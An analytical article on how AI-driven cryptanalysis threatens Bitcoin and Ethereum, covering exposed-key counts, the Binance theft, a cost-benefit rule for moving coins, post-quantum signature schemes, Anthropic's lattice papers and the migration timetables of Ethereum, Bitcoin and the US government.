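Google's Chrome team took a more concrete step on the same day. From March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, according to Chae (채). Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, so someone who recovered one of their private keys could impersonate many sites. Like the address of an exchange's reserves, such a key might be valuable enough to justify an attack that only a state could afford.

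Chrome's deadline is three to four months after the announcement, not much longer than the eight to twelve weeks Drake suggested for custodians. Replacing these keys is a lot of work, so Google evidently has serious doubts about P-256 or relying on it for much longer. But Google was one of eight technology companies that endorsed the government's guidance on 2 December, and it may just be following the NSA's list. Bitcoin's curve is not involved in either case.

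### The fall in prices

Bitcoin was close to $60,000 before the announcements of 2 December. When Basis Desk published its article on the evening of 3 December, bitcoin was at $56,109 and ether at about $1,576. Traders on the betting site Polymarket then put the chance of bitcoin falling to $45,000 by the end of the year at about 42%. It fell past that level in less than two days, and by 5 December it was at about $43,300, more than a quarter below its price before the announcements. It rose to nearly $44,700 around the time of the companies' joint statement but lost that gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

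Over those days, the NSA issued its warning, Prince and Drake posted theirs, and the market was still reacting to the theft of $6.34 billion from Binance. The timing suggests that fears about cryptography contributed to the fall, but does not show by how much. The fall also does not show that an attack exists, because traders had the same incomplete information as everyone else.

### Who else may know

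If the weaknesses have always existed, somebody may have found them before the AI companies did. Soghoian raises this possibility about the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States. Only people with access to classified information could know whether it did.

Drake had expected a responsible discoverer to prove that a break was possible without revealing the method. The companies have offered no such proof. If an attack had reduced the security of secp256k1 to 85 bits, they could not demonstrate it by signing with a recovered key, because recovering one would still take too much computation. They could use a zero-knowledge proof or break a smaller curve, but either would reveal which kind of system is weak.

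Further news from the companies may come slowly. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down their AI research on cryptography. The agency has proposed rules for any work that continues, including security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at their findings. These restrictions could keep a dangerous method from attackers for longer. They could also stop the companies from learning how much worse the weaknesses might get, while laboratories in other countries remain free to investigate. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

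## How much money is exposed and whether moving it is safer than leaving it

The unpublished discoveries may not affect secp256k1, but an attack on it would first threaten coins whose public keys are already visible. More than a third of all bitcoin is exposed in this way, according to a November count. Many of the owners could hide their keys again with a single transfer, but transfers can also go wrong, so whether to move the coins depends on which risk is greater.

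### Counting exposed bitcoin

The best-known count uses the method in Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply*, published in May 2026. The firm checks whether the ledger already shows the public key needed to spend each coin, then separates coins exposed by their address type from those exposed because the owner reused an address.

The October figures below come from Stone and the November ones from Jones (2026), in *Bitcoin Quantum Risk*. The November split was converted from percentages.

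| Date in 2026 | Exposed BTC | Share of supply | Exposed by address reuse | Exposed by address type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 6.04 million | 30.2% | 4.12 million | 1.92 million |
| October | 6.26 million | about 31% | 4.33 million | 1.94 million |
| 10 November | 7.12 million | 35.4% | about 5.19 million | about 1.93 million |

At the 7 December price, 7.12 million BTC was worth about $330 billion, though a thief could not sell nearly that much without driving the price down.

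Nearly all of the increase since May came from address reuse, and almost two-thirds of it from exchanges. The total rose by 860,000 BTC between the October and November counts. Real transfers or a change in how analysts classify addresses could explain such a large rise in a few weeks. One payment from a large wallet exposes everything left there. Classification also matters because, for example, a count that overlooks reused script-hash addresses, which many shared wallets use, can come out about 2 million BTC too low.

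Other estimates fall in the same range. EconoTimes' *About 6.9 Million Bitcoin Are Held at Addresses With Exposed Public Keys* (4 December 2026) also cites an estimate of about 6 million from the research firm Bernstein. Between 6 and 7 million BTC is probably exposed, though the exact number is uncertain. These counts rely on the public ledger, so they miss keys that owners have revealed elsewhere, for instance by sharing an xpub.

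### Who could move the exposed coins

Coins that are exposed because of their address type are the hardest to rescue, because many of their private keys may be lost. In October, about 1.71 million BTC of these coins were in very old addresses, including the roughly 1.1 million BTC usually attributed to Satoshi.

Exchanges held about 2.33 million BTC at reused addresses in November, or 11.6% of the supply. These coins are the easiest to deal with because they have active owners with paid staff. The remaining reused addresses held about 2.86 million BTC belonging to individuals, companies and funds. Some of that is probably lost too, but lost coins can't be distinguished on the ledger from coins whose owners are holding them long term. If every exchange hid its public keys, about 4.8 million BTC would still be exposed.

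Custodians differ enormously. The table gives the share of each holder's known bitcoin that Glassnode classed as exposed through reuse in May.

| Holder | Share exposed |
|---|---|
| Governments of the US, the UK and El Salvador | 0% |
| Fidelity and Cash App | about 2% |
| Coinbase | 5% |
| Grayscale | about 50% |
| Binance | 85% |
| Bitfinex, Robinhood and WisdomTree | 100% |

Glassnode warns against reading these figures as a ranking of security, and an exchange with hidden keys can still lose its coins in other ways. But the figures are relevant to the October argument because Lindell, who called Drake's warning a bad take, works for Coinbase, which had already hidden almost all its keys. Binance and Robinhood, which Drake named, had hidden few or none. Coinbase therefore had little reason to worry about exposed keys, even if Lindell was wrong about the mathematics.

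### Why the share is higher on Ethereum

Glassnode's count covers only Bitcoin. For Ethereum, Deloitte estimated some years ago that more than 65% of all ether was in accounts with exposed keys.

The share is higher because people keep using the same account, so one payment exposes both the remaining balance and whatever arrives later. Someone who has collected 100 ETH over five years and made a single payment of 0.01 ETH has exposed almost all of it.

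The Bitcoin and Ethereum percentages are not strictly comparable. Much ether is held in smart contracts, which have no private key of their own. Whether that ether is at risk depends on whose signatures the contract accepts, so analysts must either trace who controls each contract or leave contracts out. A count of ether also excludes the stablecoins and other tokens in the same accounts.

### The theft from Binance

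Some of the largest losses in cryptocurrency did not involve exposed public keys. On 29 October attackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, and Binance (2026) published its first findings on 3 November.

The attackers spent months preparing. In June an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance replaced the device and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on its wallets. In September another engineer had two job interviews, the second with someone posing as the chief executive of a nonexistent company. The attackers eventually gained access to an internal service that signs transactions and used it outside the normal withdrawal process.

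At 20:05 UTC, Binance's hot wallets, which stay online to serve withdrawals, began sending coins to the attackers. One wallet sent 18,270 BTC. Binance suspended withdrawals, but losses continued on Ethereum, where the attackers had used the signing service to give their own smart contract partial control of a wallet. The last theft was at 23:56. Binance promised to cover the whole loss itself and said that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. The FBI blamed North Korea.

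Heffernan (2026) reported in *Binance* the day after the theft that the company had found no evidence that a key had leaked. The analytics firm TRM Labs found that Binance's wallets had produced valid signatures for the attackers on one network after another. Hiding the public keys would not have helped, because the attackers did not need to work out a private key.

The theft is relevant to the risks of bunker mode. To move its reserves, an exchange has to use keys that normally stay offline, and somebody has to approve every destination. An attacker already inside the exchange could wait for that moment and substitute an address. The attackers in the theft abused EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that also lets newer wallets combine a payment and a sweep in one transaction.

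But the theft did not happen during a migration. An exchange can be infiltrated whether or not it moves its reserves, so only the added risk during the move counts against moving. The $6.34 billion shows how bad an operational failure can be, but it is weak evidence of how likely a careful transfer is to cause one.

Individuals also face operational risks. In the summer, thieves emptied wallets belonging to users of Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys. On 3 August Fortune (2026) put the losses at 1,816 BTC, including about 594 BTC taken from some 500 wallets in 25 minutes. Moving coins to a new address on the same device would presumably not have protected the victims.

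### When moving pays

A holder can compare the two dangers with a simple rule. Moving pays when:

chance of a break × protection gained > chance of a costly mistake × share of the coins lost

The chance of a break covers the holder's planning period, such as the coming year. The protection gained is the share of today's value that a hidden key would save on average. That share is small if thieves would probably not get to this particular key, or if the price would collapse anyway.

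The table applies the rule to an individual and an exchange. All the inputs are invented, and the chance of a break is the same for both.

| | Individual | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Value behind exposed keys | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Chance of a break within a year | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that thieves reach the keys before the owner reacts | 5% | 80% |
| Share of value left after the fall in price | 50% | 50% |
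| **Expected saving from moving** | **$12.50** | **$40 million** |
| Chance of a costly mistake in the move | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of the coins lost in a mistake | All | One tenth |
| Cost of staff and checks | None | $5 million |
| **Expected cost of moving** | **$100** | **$10 million** |
| Chance of a break at which moving starts to pay | 8% | 0.25% |

The individual should leave their funds where they are and the exchange should move its funds, although they agree completely about the mathematics. This is mainly because thieves would target the exchange first. Drake exempts individuals with less than $10 million for the same reason.

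The exchange has more transfers to get right, so it is more likely than the individual to make a mistake. But it can also limit the loss by moving its reserves in ten batches and stopping if the first goes wrong, whereas someone with one wallet and one backup may lose everything at once.

An individual can often risk waiting for news, also. If thieves emptied an exchange, smaller holders might have time to move their coins before anyone targeted them, though they would be competing for block space with everyone else trying to move theirs. An exchange can't rely on such a warning, because its own loss might be the first news of an attack.

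These conclusions depend heavily on the inputs, and the least certain is the 5% chance that thieves would reach the individual's keys in time. If attacks became so cheap that thieves could take every exposed coin, that figure would approach 100%, and moving would be safer for the individual once the chance of a break passed 0.4%. The chance of a mistake matters too. Someone with a good backup who only has to press "send" in a familiar Bitcoin wallet might lose the coins once in 5,000 attempts, and moving would then be safer once the chance of a break passed 0.8%. Buterin, who has lost more to botched migrations than to hacks, recommended fresh addresses only to people who could use them easily, which is much the same as what the rule implies.

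By the earlier estimates based on Laplace's rule, someone who gave even odds in 1985 that no shortcut exists, and who thinks AI now does ten years' work in one, would put the chance of a break in the coming year at 0.4%. With the inputs in the table, that is high enough for the exchange to move its money but far too low for the individual. An exchange can therefore agree with the sceptics about the mathematics and still take Drake's advice. Someone who instead started with no idea how likely a break was would put the chance at 19%, and then both should move.

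Under the rule, a dollar lost in a catastrophe counts the same as any other dollar, which understates the case for the exchange. A large company might survive losing a tenth of its reserves, as Binance survived October, but losing most of them would probably bankrupt it and leave customers with claims on a company that had little left to pay them.

### What Binance's transfer shows

Binance acted like the exchange in the table. Drake urged it to move its exposed cold storage, Basis Desk reported, and two days later it announced the transfer of more than 340,000 BTC that Rivas traced. According to a Galaxy Research analysis reported by EconoTimes, the coins included those in the largest bitcoin cold wallet with an exposed key.

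Galaxy also calculated that the amount of bitcoin it considers vulnerable fell by 3.7% that week, to below 7 million. That drop, roughly 270,000 BTC, is less than Binance moved. Either some of the coins Binance moved already had hidden keys, or other holders exposed new keys that week.

The transfer is good evidence that a large custodian can hide its reserves quickly. Drake had allowed custodians eight to twelve weeks, and Binance finished within days of its announcement, though it may have been preparing for much longer. The protection is limited. Chae (채, 2026), in *바이낸스, 콜드월렛 자산 새 주소로 나눠 옮긴다…양자 저항 아닌 임시 보호책*, calls it a temporary safeguard rather than quantum resistance.

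The transfer is not evidence that an attack exists. Binance's chief executive thinks the fear of a quantum attack is exaggerated, according to the German report *340,525 Bitcoin bewegt* (2026), and the company had commercial reasons to move the coins. The theft had happened only five weeks earlier, and the day before the announcement bitcoin fell below $42,000 for the first time in nearly three years. Customers wanted reassurance, and a large transfer visible on the public ledger is a good way to provide it.

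At the same time, Binance announced a programme that commits at least $10 million to research and migration tools for the whole industry. *Binance Pledges $10 Million to Shield Crypto From Quantum Threats* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Binance will work with existing efforts, including the Ethereum Foundation's, and may add more money later. The initial sum is about 0.06% of the value of the coins Binance had just moved. It could pay for useful software, but it is weak evidence of how seriously the company takes the danger.

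### Other custodians

There is less evidence about other custodians. Liberal TR Haber's *Binance and Major Custodians Shift Bitcoin Reserves Amid Post‑Quantum Concerns* (2026) describes "leading custodians" as moving bitcoin to quantum-resistant storage. Binance's new addresses are not quantum-resistant, because they still rely on elliptic-curve signatures, and this error makes the report weak evidence that others have followed. Galaxy Research does see a wider movement of coins to addresses with hidden keys, and said that it had consisted of early miners before Binance joined.

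Coinbase is a better test than Binance of whether a busy exchange can keep its keys hidden. In May, five months before Drake's warning, 5% of its bitcoin was exposed, which suggests that an exchange can serve customers every day while keeping nearly all its bitcoin behind a hash. Most of its competitors had been becoming more exposed. According to Glassnode, the share of exchanges' bitcoin that was safe from exposure through reuse fell from about 55% in 2018 to about 45% in May 2026. Nothing technical forced that decline, and exchanges could reverse it by no longer reusing addresses and sending change to new ones.

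## What should replace elliptic curves, and what the warning changed in migration plans

Fresh addresses protect coins only until their owners next have to sign, so both networks will eventually need signatures that do not depend on elliptic curves. NIST (2024) finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. Two of them, the lattice-based ML-DSA and the hash-based SLH-DSA, are signature schemes that could replace ECDSA. The third, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key but does not produce signatures.

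Nobody knows a practical quantum attack on either lattice-based or hash-based signatures, so the quantum threat gives little reason to prefer one to the other. The threat from AI is a reason to prefer hash-based signatures, because lattices have the kind of mathematical structure that Drake distrusts and hash functions have very little.

### What lattice-based signatures assume

Lattice schemes rely on equations that are slightly wrong on purpose. Solving them is another form of the short-vector problem. For example, school algebra solves 4a + 7b = 15 and 6a + 3b = 15, with the arithmetic modulo 17, to give a = 2 and b = 1. If the right-hand sides change by 1 each, to 16 and 14, the same algebra gives a = 13 and b = 7, which are useless as a guide to the true values. With two unknowns and a few more equations, anyone could still find a and b by trying all 289 pairs. The smallest version of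 ML-DSA has 1,024 unknowns, and every known method of finding them would take far too long.

ML-DSA signs much like Bitcoin's Schnorr scheme, but with long lists of small numbers instead of one large number. The software masks the secret with fresh random values and starts again if the result would reveal anything about the secret.

Most practical schemes use structured lattices, in which the coefficients follow a pattern. In ML-DSA, 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the pattern makes the schemes more efficient and that the best practical attacks don't use it. Designers have therefore treated structured lattices as about as hard to break as generic ones. Avoiding the pattern requires larger keys. FrodoKEM, a key-agreement scheme without it, has public keys of at least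 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM.

### What hash-based signatures assume

A hash-based signature needs only a hash function that nobody can reverse. To sign one bit, the owner picks two random secrets in advance and publishes the hash of each. The owner then reveals the first secret to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed secret and compare it with the published value. To sign a whole transaction, the owner condenses it into 256 bits and repeats this for each bit, using 512 secrets in total. The signature is the 256 revealed secrets, which take up 8,192 bytes.

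Each set of secrets is safe to use only once. After two signatures, both secrets are public at about half of the 256 positions, and a forger can use either one there. After three, only about 64 positions still constrain the forger, who could find a suitable message in roughly 2⁶⁴ attempts. Bunker mode similarly lets each address pay out only once.

Practical schemes get around this by preparing many one-time keys and hashing them together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains, which serves as a lasting public key. The owner's software must never use the same one-time key twice, which is hard to guarantee if somebody restores a wallet from an old backup. SLH-DSA avoids having to track used keys by choosing at random from a very large set, but this makes its signatures larger.

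The secrets must also be impossible to guess. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted the hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known about it. Michael DeBono used AI models to recover the title by guessing likely wordings, without reversing the hash function, according to a post by Aaronson quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). A title made of ordinary technical terms has few plausible wordings, whereas a random 256-bit secret has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

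### What the signatures cost in block space

Both replacements are far larger than an elliptic-curve signature. The table gives sizes in bytes and estimates how many simple payments would fit in a Bitcoin block. The estimates are for payments with one coin going in and two coming out, under today's block size limit and today's rule that signature data counts for a quarter as much as other data. FN-DSA is the standard NIST is preparing from Falcon.

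| Scheme | Depends on | Public key | Signature | Payments per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA or Schnorr | Elliptic curves | 33 | About 64 | 7,200 |
| FN-DSA, smaller version | Structured lattices | 897 | 666 | 2,000 |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 | 950 |
| ML-DSA, largest version | Structured lattices | 2,592 | 4,627 | 520 |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 | 480 |

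Bitcoin's capacity would fall from about 12 simple payments a second to fewer than two with the smallest version of ML-DSA, and to fewer than one with SLH-DSA. Developers could raise the block size limit, but fitting 7,200 payments in a block, about the current capacity, would add about 57 megabytes of SLH-DSA keys and signatures to each block, or 3 terabytes a year.

Signing with SLH-DSA is also slow. The version in the table needs about two million hash computations for each signature, which is a burden for a small device that stores keys. Checking a signature takes only a few thousand.

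### Anthropic's papers of 30 November

Anthropic published four papers on lattices on 30 November 2026. The main one describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The other three support the security of other lattice systems. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

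"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. An exponential attack might take 2ⁿ steps, while a quasi-polynomial one might take n raised to the power log₂ n. If n is 256, the attacks take 2²⁵⁶ and 2⁶⁴ steps. Doubling n adds 256 bits of security against the exponential attack but only 17 against the quasi-polynomial one. A designer who relied on increasing n would therefore gain much less security than expected.

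These formulas leave out constants, which determine whether the attack is practical against the real standards. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new algorithm. Older attacks need much less computation and are still infeasible. Google's quantum attack on secp256k1 would need only about 2²⁶ of its most resource-intensive operations. Delaying the move away from elliptic curves because of the lattice result would therefore mean staying with the weaker system.

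Designers strengthen ML-KEM and ML-DSA by adding blocks while keeping n at 256. Aaronson points out that the number of steps in the attack grows exponentially with a power of the number of blocks, so the practical importance of the result may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth. FN-DSA gains security by increasing n, from 512 to 1,024, so the result seems more worrying there. But Ryan notes that even these values are much smaller than the attack requires.

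The panel found that ML-KEM and ML-DSA stand for now, though it thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. It advised organisations to:

- continue moving to post-quantum cryptography
- choose the highest security level that each application can support
- combine schemes that depend on different mathematics
- design systems so that they can replace a single scheme quickly

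On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their migration, starting with the most critical systems, and said cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve. NIST chose these standards, so its confidence is not surprising, but an outside panel had reached the same conclusion about their present security. Both assessments are early, and Ryan expects the full consequences to take weeks or months to work out.

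A blockchain that followed the panel's advice to use the highest security level would lose most of the space savings that had made lattices attractive. A public key and signature for the largest version of ML-DSA take up 7,219 bytes together, compared with 7,888 for the SLH-DSA version in the table. Combining ECDSA with ML-DSA would add less than 3% to the size of the signature, but if elliptic curves then failed, only the lattice scheme would still protect the coins.

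### How far this bears out Buterin

The lattice standards have so far taken none of the "serious hits" that Buterin warned of in October. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers the supporting papers meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. If Buterin meant lattices in general, these findings count against his warning.

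His forecast looks more accurate for structured lattices. Less than two months after he made it, a result lowered confidence in them, and the panel expects that result to improve. The panel's assessment also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly fewer than exponentially many steps. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. The attack on HAWK, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), cannot count as a success for the forecast because it came in July, before he made the forecast.

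Buterin was right about where the trouble would appear, but his prediction of how much damage it would cause by October 2028 is still unproven.

The result supports Drake's argument about structure more directly, because its speed-up comes entirely from the algebraic pattern that makes these lattices efficient. EconoTimes reports that he thinks earlier publication might have changed which schemes survived NIST's selection. He also expects the constants in the attack to shrink, as such constants often have. But he is not a neutral judge, because he had chosen hashes for Ethereum well before the lattice papers appeared.

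### Ethereum's plan before October

Drake published his "lean Ethereum" roadmap in July 2025. It proposed rebuilding the network's main layers with hash-based cryptography, chiefly because of quantum computers. In an interview published as *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), he gave 2029 as his date for making Ethereum fully secure against them, three years before his own date for Q-day. (The page carries a 2025 date, but the speakers refer to January 2025 as a year ago, and the conversation appears to be the Bankless interview of March 2026.)

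Hash-based signatures are poorly suited to Ethereum's validators. The network had about a million validators in 2025, and about 30,000 vote in each 12-second slot. BLS signatures work well at this scale because software can combine many of them into one. Hash-based signatures can't be added together in this way, so 30,000 SLH-DSA signatures would take up about 240 megabytes per slot.

Under the roadmap, a computer would check all the signatures and produce one short proof, a SNARK, that it did so correctly. Other computers would then check only the proof. Validators can also use smaller signatures than SLH-DSA's, because they vote on a fixed schedule and the slot number can determine which one-time key to use. Their software must still never sign two different votes for the same slot, but Ethereum already punishes validators who do.

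### What Ethereum changed afterwards

Ethereum has changed its schedule and some of its technical choices since October. On 3 November, at the Devcon conference in Mumbai, Drake said he hoped Ethereum would complete its defences against both quantum computers and AI by December 2028. The Foundation's target was still December 2029 and covered only quantum computers, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026).

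Ten days later, a group called Ethlabs asked developers to make the threats from quantum computing and AI the network's main security priority for 2027. The proposal concentrates on validators and accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Ethlabs Urges Ethereum to Make Quantum and AI Security a 2027 Priority* (2026). Ethlabs argues that defences designed only for quantum computers would not address faster code-breaking by AI or flaws in software.

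On 24 November the Foundation's researchers recommended Keccak-256, the hash function behind Ethereum's addresses, for the new system. *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (Danga, 2026) reports that they compared it with four other candidates. BLAKE3 is faster to prove, but they rejected it because few people have tried to break it and because it mixes its input in only seven rounds, compared with 24 for Keccak-256. Poseidon, another candidate, has a simple algebraic design that reduces the computation proofs need, but Drake now wants to avoid that kind of structure. The researchers wanted a security margin wide enough that breaking the hash would require completely new cryptanalysis.

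The choice makes proofs require more computation. Danga reports that leanVM, the software that would produce them, can prove more than 500,000 Keccak operations a second on the researchers' target hardware. If checking one signature took 200 operations (an assumed figure), a single machine could handle 2,500 signatures a second, or 30,000 in a slot, which is just about enough for today's votes.

The wider proposal is called PQAI, for post-quantum and post-AI. The table sets out the replacements that EconoTimes lists.

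| In use today | Purpose | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | Account holders' signatures | Signatures built from Keccak |
| BLS | Validators' votes | Signatures built from Keccak, combined by leanVM into hash-only SNARKs |
| KZG | Commitments to large batches of data | Hash-based checks on random samples of the data |

Drake said each implementation would receive end-to-end formal verification, a computer-checked proof that the program does what its specification requires. This addresses the risk that newly written signature software can contain mistakes thieves could exploit, a more familiar danger than new mathematics. It can't show that Keccak itself is secure.

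Using one hash function for everything goes against the panel's advice to combine different foundations. If someone found a way to reverse Keccak, they could forge both payments and votes. The Foundation's choice is defensible because Ethereum already depends on Keccak for its addresses and its record of every balance. A second signature scheme would not remove that dependence, but it would protect against a design mistake in the first scheme.

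By 1 December, EconoTimes reported, Drake was saying that the Foundation had moved its target to mid-2028. He also said it had set up a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and given the team access to undisclosed advanced AI models. The team could produce the evidence both sides lack if the Foundation publishes the team's failures as well as its successes.

The new date is about 18 months earlier than the old one. Danga was still reporting a 2029 deadline on 25 November, seven weeks after Drake's October warning, and the date changed around the time of the lattice papers. The warning probably helped to prepare the change, and the run of AI results since then made it easier to justify. The move to hash-based cryptography began before the warning and those results.

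Ethereum changes its rules through scheduled upgrades called forks. Developers are aiming to include PQAI in a fork provisionally named I*, but might include it in the preceding one, Hegota, instead. Either way, mid-2028 is an ambitious target. The Merge, the 2022 upgrade that replaced Ethereum's miners with validators, came years later than developers first hoped. Ordinary account holders would also have to switch to the new signatures after the fork, so the fork alone would not make the network safe.

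### Bitcoin's draft proposal

Bitcoin has no comparable timetable. Its best-known proposal, Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 360 (BIP-360), dates from 2024 and was still a draft when it was revised in early 2026. It would add an address type similar to Taproot, but with a hash on the ledger instead of a public key.

BIP-360 does not replace elliptic-curve signatures. Earlier versions specified post-quantum schemes, but the current draft leaves these for a later proposal. On its own, BIP-360 would therefore give users of Taproot's features the same temporary protection as bunker mode.

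The hash would also make a later change easier, because it can cover several ways of spending a coin and the owner reveals only the one they use. If Bitcoin later accepted SLH-DSA, for example, an owner could include both a curve key and an SLH-DSA key. They could keep paying with small curve signatures and save the larger SLH-DSA signatures for an emergency. But the network would need to disable curve signatures before thieves could use the keys those payments had exposed.

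None of this is likely to happen quickly. Taproot, which was not especially controversial, took nearly four years from its first public proposal in January 2018 to its activation in November 2021. Bitcoin's ledger held some 170 million separate coins in 2025, and moving them all would fill every block for about 80 days, even with today's small signatures and no other payments.

### Coins whose owners never move them

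No new signature scheme can protect coins that nobody moves. In the same interview Drake put the amount at about 2 million BTC, or 10% of the supply, with a plausible range of 5% to 15%. He said Bitcoin's users could either burn these coins, by changing the rules so that nobody can ever spend them, or leave them for whoever breaks the keys first.

Burning the coins would prevent a thief from selling a tenth of all bitcoin. But a network known for strong property rights would have confiscated people's money, including that of living owners who had not been paying attention. Drake thought short-term interests favoured burning the coins and long-term interests favoured leaving them alone.

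If users couldn't agree, Bitcoin might split into two versions, one with the coins burned and one without. Everybody would hold both and could sell the one they disliked. Drake suggested that a few very large holders might settle the matter this way. He named Michael Saylor, who he said favours burning and whose company, Strategy, owns more bitcoin than any other listed company.

Any rule would also need a cut-off date. Drake suggested one of Bitcoin's halvings, the scheduled cuts in miners' rewards about every four years, because nobody could accuse the developers of picking the date to suit themselves. But on 2 December, 200 BTC moved after 17 years. If Bitcoin had already burned every coin that had not moved since even the first halving, in 2012, an owner who was apparently alive and careful would have lost more than $10 million.

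Jameson Lopp, a Bitcoin security specialist, and several colleagues proposed a gentler timetable in July 2025. The network would stop accepting payments to old types of address three years after BIP-360 took effect, and would stop accepting elliptic-curve signatures two years after that. A possible third stage would let owners recover frozen coins by proving they knew the seed phrase. Five years' notice is generous to owners but much too long if Drake is right about 2027 or 2028.

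### Government deadlines

The US government had set deadlines before Drake's warning. Matishak and Martin report that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 giving federal agencies until 2035 to complete their migration. The most valuable and critical systems must use post-quantum methods for setting up keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. On 27 October NIST (2026) published a report on timelines and migration work for federal agencies. NIST had issued a draft timeline in November 2024, so the report was hardly a response to Drake.

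The table separates the plans that existed before his October post from the position two months later.

| | Before 7 October 2026 | By 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Hash-based cryptography by 2029, against quantum computers | Mid-2028, against AI as well |
| Bitcoin | Draft BIP-360, no activation date | No activation date |
| US government | 2030 and 2031 for critical systems, 2035 for the rest | Same deadlines, but the NSA and NIST urge faster work |
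| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

Only the change in the first row can be partly attributed to Drake's warning. The NSA's guidance and the AI companies' new schedule followed from the companies' own discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography, which could delay a public rediscovery.

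Ethereum now plans to finish migrating about three years before the government's deadline for signatures. The government could replace signatures after key exchange because a forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old scheme, and a government department can stop accepting it on a date it chooses. Bitcoin must keep accepting old signatures until every owner has moved their coins, unless its users agree to freeze the coins that haven't moved.
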